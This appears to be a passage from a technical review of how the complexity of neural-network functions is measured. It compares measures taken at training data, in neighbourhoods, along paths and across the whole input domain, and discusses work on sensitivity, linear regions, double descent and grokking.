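# Measuring the complexity of a learned function near its data and across the whole input domain

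## What it means to measure complexity over a region of inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. But the trained network returns an output for every input of the right length, and almost none of those inputs resemble the training examples.

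Researchers measure the complexity of a learned function mainly because they hope it will predict errors on new data. This hope goes back to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The number of parameters turned out to be a poor guide. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) describes networks with so many parameters that they fit their training data exactly, yet still make few errors on test data. Much work therefore studies the function itself, for instance how steeply its outputs change when its inputs change. Steepness varies from input to input, so any single figure for a network's complexity depends on which inputs researchers chose to evaluate.

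### Possible inputs and likely inputs

The *input domain* of a network is the set of all inputs it can accept, whether or not they ever occur. For greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the domain contains 256^784 images, a number with 1,889 digits. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) used 6,742 images of the digit 1 from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits in that format. The *training support* is the part of the domain from which training examples can come. It includes handwritten digits that are not in the training set but could have appeared in another sample, and it excludes images of random static.

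Natural data such as images and text also seem to lie on or near a set of much lower dimension than the domain around it. This is the manifold hypothesis, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026) discuss in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, and the set is called the *data manifold*. A curved sheet of paper in a room is a similar set, since locating a point takes three numbers in the room but only two on the sheet. The survey reports an estimated dimension of 8 to 11 for images of the digit 1, which have 784 pixels, and *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) reports an estimate of 25 to 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Away from the manifold, most pixel arrays are meaningless noise, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes for pictures of faces.

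These figures are uncertain. The survey's eight estimators gave values from 7.9 to 84.7 for the same images of the digit 1. Schulte and Rügamer show that two common estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high, and note that researchers still debate the hypothesis itself.

The distinction between likely and merely possible inputs also gives "generalization" two meanings. *In-distribution generalization* is accuracy on new inputs drawn from the training distribution, such as more handwritten digits from the same source. *Out-of-distribution behaviour* is what the network does on inputs from a different distribution or from outside the training support. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a training set alone never determines whether a solution generalizes well, because that depends on the evaluation distribution. A complexity measure that predicts one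 kind of generalization may therefore not predict the other.

### ReLU networks, slopes and linear regions

Most of the measures below are easiest to understand for ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of the result. For a given input, each unit is either on, and passes its value along, or off, and returns zero. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds fixed vectors, so it is a single affine function Ax + b. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron called a *linear region*, as Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021) explain in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) mentions cases in which neighbouring regions have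 different patterns but the same affine function, for example where a whole layer is off.

A network with two units is enough for an illustration:

r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

This function is 0 up to x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 from there on. It has three linear regions, with slopes 0, 1 and 0.

A network with more regions can change slope in more places. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) uses a sine curve to show how this helps, since four well-placed straight pieces follow one period of the curve better than any two can. But the density of regions is an imperfect measure of complexity, because the function may have almost the same slope in two neighbouring regions. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) therefore treats the density of regions and the nonlinearity of the function separately and studies how they relate.

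When a function has many inputs and outputs, its slope at a point is a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian* J. The entry J_ij is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The *Jacobian norm* used here is the Frobenius norm ‖J‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) justify this choice by calculating the effect of adding a small random perturbation to the input x. If the perturbation's coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance ε, the expected squared change in the outputs is about ε‖J‖². The Jacobian norm therefore describes sensitivity averaged over all directions in which the input might move.

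The *Lipschitz constant* is a worst-case measure, the largest ratio of output change to input change, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs of points in a stated region. For a function with one output on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), it equals the steepest gradient in the region. On a region with gaps, the two can differ. The ramp r has zero slope wherever x < 0 or x > 1, yet two points on opposite sides of the gap can have a ratio close to 1. "The Lipschitz constant on the data" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which pairs of points are included.

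### One formula and five kinds of region

A large share of the measures in use combine two ingredients. One is a local quantity c(f, x), a number that describes the function f at the input x or right around it. The other is a *probe distribution* μ, the distribution of inputs at which someone evaluates c. The measure is the average

C(f; μ) = E[c(f, x)], with x drawn from μ,

or else the maximum of c over a region.

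Dherin and colleagues take the squared Jacobian norm of the raw class scores as c and the training set as μ, and call the result geometric complexity. Novak and colleagues leave the norm unsquared, differentiate the class probabilities instead of the scores, and average over test points. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, let c be the density of boundaries between linear regions in a vanishingly small ball around x, averaged over small random shifts of the biases. They average over the data distribution because, they write, model complexity is most relevant near the dataset. That premise is natural for in-distribution generalization but disputed for out-of-distribution behaviour.

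Some measures score a whole list of outputs at once, so using them requires choosing which inputs the outputs come from. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) scores functions of seven binary variables by Lempel-Ziv complexity, a compression-based estimate of how irregular a string of outputs is.

The regions in the literature run from very narrow to complete:

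- Training points only, as in geometric complexity.
- Small neighbourhoods of data points, as in the local complexity of Patel and Montúfar.
- Paths between data points. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work that tracked how much the output varies along such paths.
- Random or evenly spaced points in a box. The same paper cites a Fourier analysis on evenly sampled inputs.
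- All inputs, which is practical when the domain is small. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, and a computer can go through every one.

The choice of region can matter a lot even for a two-unit network such as the ramp r. Suppose the training points are −1 and 2.

| Region | Mean absolute slope of r | Steepest slope of r |
|---|---|---|
| The two training points | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbourhoods of radius 0.5 around them | 0 | 0 |
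| The straight path from −1 to 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Uniformly random points in [−10, 10] | 1/20 | 1 |
| All real numbers | No uniform distribution exists; the mean over ever larger boxes tends to 0 | 1 |

Enlarging the region can never lower the steepest slope, but it can raise or lower the mean slope. Here the mean is highest on the path, because the path covers the whole rise and little else.

Dherin and colleagues give a formula for the geometric complexity of any ReLU network. If the network computes A_i x + b_i on linear region i, and n_i of the |D| training points fall in that region, then the geometric complexity is the sum of (n_i / |D|) ‖A_i‖² over all regions. A region without a training point has weight zero, however steep the function is inside it. Dherin and colleagues also prove that, with k outputs and d inputs, geometric complexity is at most min(k, d) times the square of the Lipschitz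 constant over the whole domain. A gentle slope everywhere therefore guarantees a low average at the data, but, as they note, a low average at the data does not limit how steep the function can be where there are no data.

Many measures use only the training points, in large part because measuring complexity over a region takes much more computation. A fuller measure would be the Dirichlet energy of a function, which is the integral of its squared slope over a region. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) calls the exact energy of a high-dimensional deep network intractable because it requires an integral over the entire input space, and treats the average at the training points as an estimate. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) defines the energy over the smallest polytope that contains the data points, but also evaluates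 it only at those points, using equal weights in place of volumes.

Averaging over data points instead of over the polytope changes the quantity being measured. The average over data points estimates the mean over the data distribution, which concentrates near the manifold, while most of the polytope's volume may lie elsewhere. This estimate would be unbiased for a function chosen before the data were seen, but it can be biased here because training fit the function to these same points. Novak and colleagues avoid that problem by evaluating at held-out test points, but this still leaves the region between and beyond the data unmeasured.

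How much we can infer about a function from its slope at the data also depends on the shape of the training support. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) derives a bound on classification error from geometric complexity. The proof requires the data distribution to satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that the variance of any function is at most a constant times the mean of its squared slope. A function with small slopes must then stay near its average. The inequality fails if the support falls into separate pieces, because a function can be flat on each piece and take a different value on each, as the ramp does when the data lie below 0 and above 1.

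Munn and colleagues consider it normal for image data to have a connected support, since one image can be smoothly morphed into another. Schulte and Rügamer cite contrary evidence from a 2023 paper by Brown and colleagues that images of different classes seem to lie on disconnected manifolds in many common datasets. If so, a classifier could have zero slope at every image and change its output only in the gaps between manifolds, and an average of the slope over images would not reflect those changes.

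### A ranking that reverses

Novak and colleagues begin their study of image classifiers on and off the training data with two functions of one variable, f(x) = x³ sin x and g(x) = x. The function f looks more complicated than g. We can compare them using the absolute slope as c and the uniform distribution on an interval [−a, a] as μ. The average absolute slope of g is 1 for every a.

The slope of f is 3x² sin x + x³ cos x. When x is small, this is close to 4x³, so the average of its absolute value over [−0.01, 0.01] is about 0.01³, or 10⁻⁶. In that interval, f is nearly constant at 0, and g is about a million times more sensitive.

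On [−10, 10], the quickest way to find the mean absolute slope is to add up the rises and falls. The graph of f is symmetric about zero, so the right half is enough. From 0 the function climbs to 9.4 near x = 2.46, drops to −124.3 near x = 5.23, climbs to 518.7 near x = 8.20, and falls to −544.0 at x = 10. These rises and falls total about 1,849 over a horizontal distance of 10, so the mean absolute slope is 184.9. The steepest slope also increases, from 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the narrow interval to about 1,002 on the wide one.

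So g is more complex than f on the narrow interval but less complex on the wide one. The ranking changes at a half-width of about 1.07, where a² sin a, the average slope of f for small intervals, passes 1. A few distant probes can dominate the average and reverse the ranking. If a probe distribution draws 99 per cent of its points from the narrow interval and 1 per cent from the wide one, the average is about 1.85 for f and 1 for g. An experimenter who happens to draw none of these distant points will report an average of about 10⁻⁶ for f.

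*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) proves a similar dependence for whole families of functions. It separates the complexity of a model from that of a single function, because a complex model can still produce a simple function, for example when all its parameters are zero. Its measure is one minus the average squared cosine similarity between the feature vectors that a model assigns to two random inputs. One example is the Gaussian kernel, which compares inputs by the distance between them. If the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with equal spread in every direction, the measure for a fixed kernel rises from 0 to 1 as that spread grows from zero to infinity.

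### Parity on half of its inputs

We can check every case when the domain is finite. The seven-bit parity function returns 0 when the number of ones in its input is even and 1 when it is odd. Suppose the training support consists of the 64 inputs with an even number of ones, and the training set contains all of them. The training outputs then form a string of 64 zeros, which is as regular as a string can be. The constant function 0 produces the same string on these inputs, so both functions are *interpolators*, meaning that they give the right output on every training example.

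Parity changes its output when any one bit of its input is flipped, so its sensitivity is 7, the maximum, at all 128 inputs, while the constant function's is 0. The training data can't be used to detect this difference, because the closest training inputs differ in two bits. In all, 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) fit the training set, one for each way of filling in the other 64 outputs.

If either parity or the constant function is the true rule, the other scores 100 per cent on new draws from the training distribution and 0 per cent on inputs with an odd number of ones. The two functions have the same outputs on the training support, so no measure computed from those outputs can distinguish them, even with every possible training example.

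In this small domain, the one-flip neighbourhoods of the training inputs cover all 128 inputs. The parity example therefore shows that a function's complexity can differ between its values on the training inputs and the neighbourhoods of those inputs, while x³ sin x shows that it can differ between a neighbourhood and the wider domain. A low complexity score on a narrower set does not limit the score on a wider one.

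Which interpolator training finds is an empirical question, and experiments on Boolean functions with part of the domain missing test it directly. The input distribution can determine whether training finds parity at all. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Daniely and Malach proved in 2020 that networks trained by gradient descent can learn parities under certain non-uniform input distributions, which avoid a known barrier to learning them.

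## Sensitivity of image classifiers on and off the training data

The functions x³ sin x and x were chosen so that the more complex one near the data is the simpler one across the whole domain. Novak and colleagues then asked whether trained image classifiers are also simple near their data and complicated elsewhere. They measured sensitivity along paths that approach and leave training images. In a separate experiment, they compared thousands of networks to see whether the less sensitive ones make fewer errors on new images.

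### Slopes and transitions

All their networks were fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every output of the layer before it, and had no biases. The last step of a classifier is the softmax, which turns the scores f₁, …, fₙ for the n classes into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The first measure is the Jacobian norm of these probabilities, averaged over test images, and it requires no labels.

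The second measure counts *transitions*, the boundaries between linear regions that a path crosses. Each ReLU unit gets the code 1 where it is on and 0 where it is off, and c(z) is the list of codes of all units at the input z. Along a closed path with k evenly spaced points z₀, …, z_{k−1}, the count is

t = Σ_i ‖c(z_i) − c(z_{i+1})‖₁,

where the last point is followed by the first. Each term is the number of units that switch between two neighbouring points. On the ramp r, a walk from −1 to 2 crosses two transitions, at 0 and at 1. The count misses any region narrower than the spacing of the points, so Novak and colleagues placed 2²⁰ points, about a million, on each path.

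To compare networks, the researchers shifted a single test image sideways one pixel at a time until it returned to its starting position, then connected successive shifts with straight lines to form a path. A shifted digit is still a digit, so the path stays close to realistic images.

Both measures are averages, unlike the maximum slopes that *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) studies.

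### Three ellipses through the space of digits

For the comparison on and off the data, Novak and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units on MNIST. They repeated the training 128 times and averaged the results. The networks classified every training image correctly. The researchers then measured sensitivity along three kinds of ellipse in the 784-dimensional input space:

- A random ellipse, centred on zero, with two random vectors as its axes. Its points have about the same length as the training images but almost certainly never come near one.
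- An ellipse through three training images of different digits.
- An ellipse through three training images of the same digit.

The second and third kinds come from a simple construction. An affine map takes the three images to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the ellipse is the set of inputs that the map sends to the circle through those corners. If the images x₁, x₂ and x₃ sit at angles θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, the input at angle θ is

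z(θ) = Σ_i [1/3 + (2/3) cos(θ − θ_i)] x_i.

At θ = θ₁ the weights are 1, 0 and 0, so the input is the first image. Halfway between the first two images the weights are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so the input is a blend of two digits with a faint negative of the third. This blend doesn't look like handwriting when the digits differ, but it may still resemble a seven if all three are sevens, for example, so the third ellipse should stay closer to the data manifold than the second. Novak and colleagues caution that this may not hold for images more complicated than MNIST digits.

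The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each of the three training images and rose between them, more so between different digits than between examples of the same digit. It was uniform along random ellipses. The density of transitions between linear regions followed the same pattern. In a flat slice through a second network's input space, training points also lay where the boundaries between regions were sparse.

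The agreement between the two measures matters because the softmax alone could produce the first result. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 at every training image, and the softmax is nearly flat there, regardless of how the scores vary. But transitions occur inside the network, before the softmax, so the softmax cannot explain their lower density near training images. However, the experiment covers only one architecture and one easy dataset.

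### Sensitivity and errors across 2,160 networks

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10 or its 100-class relative, CIFAR-100. The networks were 1 to 65,536 units wide and 2 to 65 layers deep. The settings also included five activation functions, five optimizers, several learning rates and starting scales for the weights, and either true or random labels.

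The main comparison on CIFAR-10 uses only the 2,160 networks that fit the training set perfectly. This excludes networks that do badly because they never learned the training data. The *generalization gap* is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so for the remaining networks it equals the test error.

Novak and colleagues found that networks with a lower Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a smaller generalization gap on all four image datasets they considered, a correlation they call strong. Network size and training loss predicted the gap much less well. The network with the smallest gap had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data, and its training loss was many orders of magnitude higher than that of networks that generalized worse.

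The transition count did not generally correlate with the gap, probably because it sums over all units, so a wide network has more units that can switch even if its output is no more complicated. We can infer little from this about the choice of region, because the paths for the count also stayed near the data.

Paired comparisons remove the problem of size. Here Novak and colleagues took two networks with identical settings except for one, and checked whether the one with the smaller gap was also less sensitive. They varied four things:

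- **Labels.** Networks trained on true labels had a smaller gap and a lower Jacobian norm than those trained on random labels.
- **Data augmentation**, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. It reduced both quantities. Few augmented networks fit the original images perfectly, so the researchers checked that test accuracy had really risen and that the gap had not shrunk only because training accuracy fell.
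- **Activation function.** ReLU networks tended to do better on both counts than networks with the HardSigmoid, which is flat outside a narrow band. This is a little surprising, since a ReLU's output has no upper limit.
- **Batch size.** Training on small batches gave a smaller gap and a lower Jacobian norm than training on all 50,000 images at once.

The transition count agreed with the gap in the first three comparisons but not in the fourth. The fourth is also the hardest to interpret, because its pairs differ in algorithm as well as batch size. Only L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature, used the full batch.

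These networks provide no evidence about the region between training images. The ellipses show that sensitivity is higher there, but Novak and colleagues did not test whether a network's sensitivity on the ellipses, or at random inputs, predicts its gap. An off-data measurement might have predicted the gap as well as the Jacobian norm at test images did, or better.

### Confident mistakes

Novak and colleagues also plotted the Jacobian norm against the loss at single test images, for five networks on each dataset, because averages over 10,000 test images may not reflect individual ones. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, so a low norm at an image does not guarantee a correct answer.

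The softmax explains this. With two classes, let s be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the first class. The chain rule gives

slope of p = p(1 − p) × slope of s.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p = 0.9999. If the scores have the same slope at two inputs with these probabilities, the probability is about 2,500 times flatter at the second. The factor is just as small when p = 0.0001. It does not depend on which class is correct, so when a network gives a wrong class a probability near 1, its probabilities are as flat there as they would be if that class were correct.

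Novak and colleagues derive a version for n classes. They assume that the scores are about equally steep for every class and at every input, and write M for the average squared slope of a score. If p is the probability of the correct class, the slope of that probability then lies approximately between

√(n/(n − 1)) · √M · p(1 − p) and √2 · √M · p(1 − p).

With ten classes, the two limits differ by a factor of only 1.34. Both peak at p = 1/2, where the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, is 0.69, and fall towards zero when the loss is very small or very large. A comparison of the limits with 1,000 test images on one CIFAR-10 network showed a close relationship.

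This analysis also suggests a less interesting explanation for the main correlation. If the scores are about equally steep everywhere, the Jacobian norm varies between images only because the probabilities do. Its average then partly measures how often a network is undecided, and a network that is undecided about more test images will usually misclassify more of them. Consistent with this explanation, Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian norm of the scores, without the softmax, was less predictive of test performance. Their main result may therefore be weaker evidence about the smoothness of the underlying function than it first appears.

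Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the opposite for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They compared the Jacobian norm with a cheaper measure, the variance of the average output change after adding random noise to the input. For four standard architectures (VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34) trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations with test loss were:

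| Measure | After the softmax | Before the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.116 | 0.414 |
| Response to random noise | 0.381 | 0.648 |

Novak and colleagues' measure is the weakest of the four, but the two teams were predicting different things. Multiplying all scores before the softmax by ten doesn't change accuracy, but it makes the scores ten times steeper and the loss on confident mistakes about ten times larger. The scale of the scores therefore links their slopes to test loss but not to accuracy. This could explain the disagreement, though the architectures also differ.

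Forouzesh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of test loss and of noise response before the softmax, across a larger set of convolutional networks trained on part of CIFAR-10. For a few architectures, they also measured the response at training images and found it practically the same as at test images. Near the data, it therefore seems to matter little whether the response is measured at training images or at new images of the same kind.

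### Low sensitivity without generalization

Results from the 2,160 networks don't show whether low sensitivity causes good generalization, because the same settings might produce both. The clearest evidence that one can occur without the other comes from Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, with wrong labels on a fifth of the training images. As width grows in such experiments, test error falls, rises to a peak near the width at which networks can first fit every training label, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

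Gamba and colleagues measured how steeply the loss changes with the input at training images and in volumes around them. To stay near the data manifold, they moved away from each image by removing more and more of its fine detail. The slopes peaked at nearly the same network width as test error and then fell with it. In the widest networks, the loss was flat around both correctly labelled and mislabelled images, so these networks confidently gave the wrong label to everything near a mislabelled image. The pattern held for ResNet18s trained with the usual methods, so the link between slope and error isn't limited to fully connected networks.

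Gamba and colleagues then trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with every label wrong. The slopes again peaked and then fell as width increased, but test accuracy stayed near chance. In another experiment they mislabelled 80 per cent of the training images in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes. Test error still showed double descent for the untouched classes but not for the corrupted ones, although the function became smoother around both.

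Novak and colleagues' pairs also include random labels, which raise sensitivity. This is compatible with Gamba and colleagues' result, because Novak and colleagues change the labels and keep the architecture fixed, while Gamba and colleagues change the width and keep the labels fixed. Low sensitivity around the training data means that a network's answers are stable there, which helps on new images only if the nearby labels are mostly right.

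Reducing the slopes during training tests causation directly. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) does this by penalizing a different norm of the Jacobian, the slope of whichever output is steepest. The penalty improved both test performance and resistance to adversarial perturbations in a WideResNet-16-10, a wide convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and the larger TinyImageNet. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, at least for data with mostly correct labels, although the penalty may also change other properties of the network.

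Other recent work measures different aspects of sensitivity. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) replaces the size of the Jacobian with its effective rank, roughly the number of independent input directions to which an image encoder responds. The hypothesis is that encoders need many such directions to represent combinations of features, which would make a broad response desirable. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) discusses average sensitivity in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Average sensitivity is the expected change in output after a change to one token (a word or piece of a word). The paper proposes adding noise to all tokens at once instead, which also tests the model further from the original input.

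### Directions that training can change

Sensitivity depends on the direction in which the input changes, as well as on where in the input space it is measured. If a pixel is zero in every training image, for example, gradient descent never adjusts the first-layer weights attached to it, because their gradients are proportional to the pixel's value. The network will still respond if that pixel is nonzero in a new image, but the response passes through first-layer weights that keep their random starting values.

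Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, generalize this idea and add the effect of architecture. For a network with one output f, they take the gradient ∇f with respect to the input and define the *average geometry*

G = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

averaged over randomly initialized networks and over inputs from a probe distribution. The eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues are the directions in which networks of that architecture tend to respond strongly before they have seen any data.

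One of their examples is small enough to work through. Take an input with three numbers, a filter with weights θ₁ and θ₂ that slides over neighbouring pairs, and an output that averages the two results:

f(x) = ½[θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃]

If the weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, G is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. The eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 is (1, −1, 1). Moving the input in this direction changes the output by ½[θ₁ − (θ₁ + θ₂) + θ₂] = 0 for any weights, so training cannot make the network respond to it.

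Let S be the unnormalized covariance of the training inputs. Movahedi and colleagues prove that, for a very wide convolutional network with one linear layer and average pooling, the first change in the average geometry is proportional to GSG. Sensitivity then changes only in directions in which the data vary and to which the architecture already responds. For fully connected ReLU networks, G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the architecture responds equally in all directions. With one hidden layer, many units and high-dimensional inputs, the change approaches a multiple of S. In their geometric invariance hypothesis, they conjecture that the GSG rule holds at the start of training for other architectures, and that sensitivity in the directions it excludes stays nearly unchanged until the end of training.

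To test this, they relabelled CIFAR images according to a single direction u, for example by the sign of x·u + b, and trained three architectures until each fit the training set perfectly. Test accuracy fell as they moved u to directions with smaller eigenvalues of GSG, and it fell more abruptly when the labels were a quadratic or sinusoidal function of x·u. In another experiment, the networks could use either a linear feature or a more complicated one. They relied on the linear feature when it lay in a direction that G favours, and on the more complicated one otherwise. Which functions are "simple" for a network therefore depends partly on its architecture.

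Movahedi and colleagues also probed networks far from the data. They estimated G at Gaussian noise inputs close to zero, using 10,000 untrained networks, and this estimate predicted accuracy on held-out images. So measurements away from the data can help predict in-distribution generalization. But they compared different labelling rules for a given architecture, whereas Novak and colleagues compared different networks on a given task, and a measure that predicts accuracy across labelling rules may not predict it across networks.

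The invariance also reflects how slowly the network learns in the unfavoured directions. When Movahedi and colleagues increased the training set for a ResNet18 from 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the network could fit data that varied mainly in those directions. They attribute this to the larger number of training steps, because the network again had difficulty when they enlarged the batches to keep that number fixed. Their proofs cover networks with one or two hidden layers, and their experiments use small image datasets, with normalization layers removed for tests on real images. Because G averages over inputs, it explains which directions training changes but not why sensitivity is lower at the training images than between them.

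## Where linear regions gather during training

In the trained networks that Novak and colleagues examined, the boundaries between linear regions were sparse around training images and denser between those images. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked these boundaries throughout training and found that this pattern appears late, after a period in which boundaries crowd around the training images.

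The title refers to *grokking*, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fit its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers that did modular arithmetic. Humayun and colleagues looked for a similar delay in accuracy on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer.

### Counting the boundaries near an input

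An exact count of linear regions is intractable for a deep network with many inputs. Humayun and colleagues therefore estimate local complexity at an input x in four steps:

1. Pick P random directions v₁, …, v_P at right angles to each other, and mark the 2P points x ± r·v_p. These are the corners of a cross-polytope, a shape that is a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. It serves as the neighbourhood of x.
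2. Compute the value of each first-layer unit at every corner, before the ReLU. If a unit is positive at some corners and negative at others, its boundary cuts through the neighbourhood, so it adds one to the count.
3. Pass the corners through the first layer and treat the shape they now span as the neighbourhood for the second layer. Count again, and continue through the network.
4. Add up the counts for all layers.

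For example, the two units of the ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) have the values x and x − 1 before the ReLU. Around x = 0.95 with r = 0.1, the neighbourhood's two corners are 0.85 and 1.05. The first unit is positive at both corners, but the second changes sign, from −0.15 to 0.05, so the count is 1. Around x = −1 or x = 2, the count is 0 because neither unit changes sign.

The method counts units instead of regions because N boundaries can cut a D-dimensional neighbourhood into roughly N^D regions. The third step is an approximation because a layer can bend the neighbourhood in ways the corners alone don't capture. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large neighbourhoods but stayed small for r up to 0.014. Humayun and colleagues also compared their estimate with an exact count of regions around 500 training images at 20 stages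 of training, and the two changed in similar ways.

Most of the experiments use P = 25 and r = 0.005, which makes the measure extremely local. A first-layer boundary at distance d from x, with unit normal n, is counted only if r times the largest |n·v_p| is at least d. For 25 random directions v_p in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, this maximum is typically about 0.08, so a boundary has to pass within about 0.0004 of the image to be counted.

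### A fall, a rise and a second fall

For the main experiment on MNIST, Humayun and colleagues trained a four-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 images. They trained it for 10⁵ steps with 200 images per step, using each image about 20,000 times. They estimated local complexity at all 1,000 training images, 10,000 test images, and 10,000 random points drawn uniformly from the domain of the data.

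They also attacked the test images after every training step using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss while keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. The values of ε ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

Local complexity near the data fell at first, then rose, and began a second fall after about 10⁴ steps. Accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise at roughly the same time as the second fall. Accuracy on ordinary test images had levelled off before the second fall, though Humayun and colleagues are not entirely consistent about when. They write in the main text that local complexity generally rises until the network fits its training data, but in an appendix they place the peak of both training and test accuracy on MNIST in the first fall.

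A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Its adversarial accuracy began to rise after 10⁴ steps and nearly matched its test accuracy after 2 × 10⁵. Humayun and colleagues also report the second fall in transformers trained on modular addition and on Shakespeare's text. When they multiplied the starting weights of the MNIST network by eight, which is known to cause grokking, test accuracy itself improved late, and the second fall again came before the improvement.

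In the runs with ordinary starting weights, local complexity near the data changed a great deal while accuracy on new data of the same kind hardly changed. Accuracy on adversarial images, which are close to the data but not drawn from the same distribution, did change with local complexity. Even so, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.03 moves an image by 0.84, which is 168 times the radius of the neighbourhoods in which Humayun and colleagues counted boundaries. They report similar dynamics for larger neighbourhoods, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the tiny radius.

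Whether the probes were training or test images mattered only in some networks. In the MNIST networks, local complexity rose most sharply at the training images and later fell below its level at the test images. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the curves for training and test images were almost indistinguishable, much as Forouzesh and colleagues found for the response to noise.

Adding correctly labelled MNIST images made the second fall in local complexity happen earlier, while adding randomly labelled ones prolonged the rise at training and test images. Random labels had less effect on local complexity at random points, so measurements there were less informative about how much the network had to memorize.

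### The boundaries no probe could find

Humayun and colleagues were puzzled that local complexity also decreased at the random points during the second fall. If the boundaries were only moving from the images to the rest of the input domain, more boundaries should have appeared near the random points. From the three averages alone, the function appeared to be getting simpler everywhere.

To find the missing boundaries, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam, a program that calculates from the weights exactly where each unit switches on or off in a two-dimensional slice of the input space. They chose a slice through three training images. During the second fall, the boundaries between linear regions gathered along the *decision boundary*, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. They call this *region migration*.

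They also counted the regions in four patches of equal area, late in the training of the network with enlarged starting weights. The two patches at the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. The function was also steepest along the decision boundary. A classifier that is nearly flat around its training images has to change its output somewhere, and a dense band of regions lets it do so over a short distance.

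Random probes miss such a band because it has very little volume, just as a sample could miss the few distant points that mattered for x³ sin x. Even probes drawn uniformly from the whole domain may miss the places where the function is complicated.

The slices are strong evidence that regions gather at the decision boundary, but they are only planes through training images in a few small networks, so they can't establish that every region boundary that left the neighbourhood of the probes ended up at the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues also have no theory of the timing. A function that bends mainly at its decision boundary needs most of its regions there, but this doesn't explain why regions first gather around the training images.

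### Earlier counts on and off the data

Four years earlier, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) compared training, test and random inputs during training in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*. Their method gives an upper limit on the number of regions in a sphere of radius r. Moving the input by at most r changes a first-layer unit's value before the ReLU by at most r times the length of its weight vector. A unit whose value at the centre is further from zero than this can't switch on or off anywhere in the sphere. The algorithm carries similar limits through the later layers. If C units might switch, the sphere contains at most 2^C regions, so it contains exactly one when C is zero.

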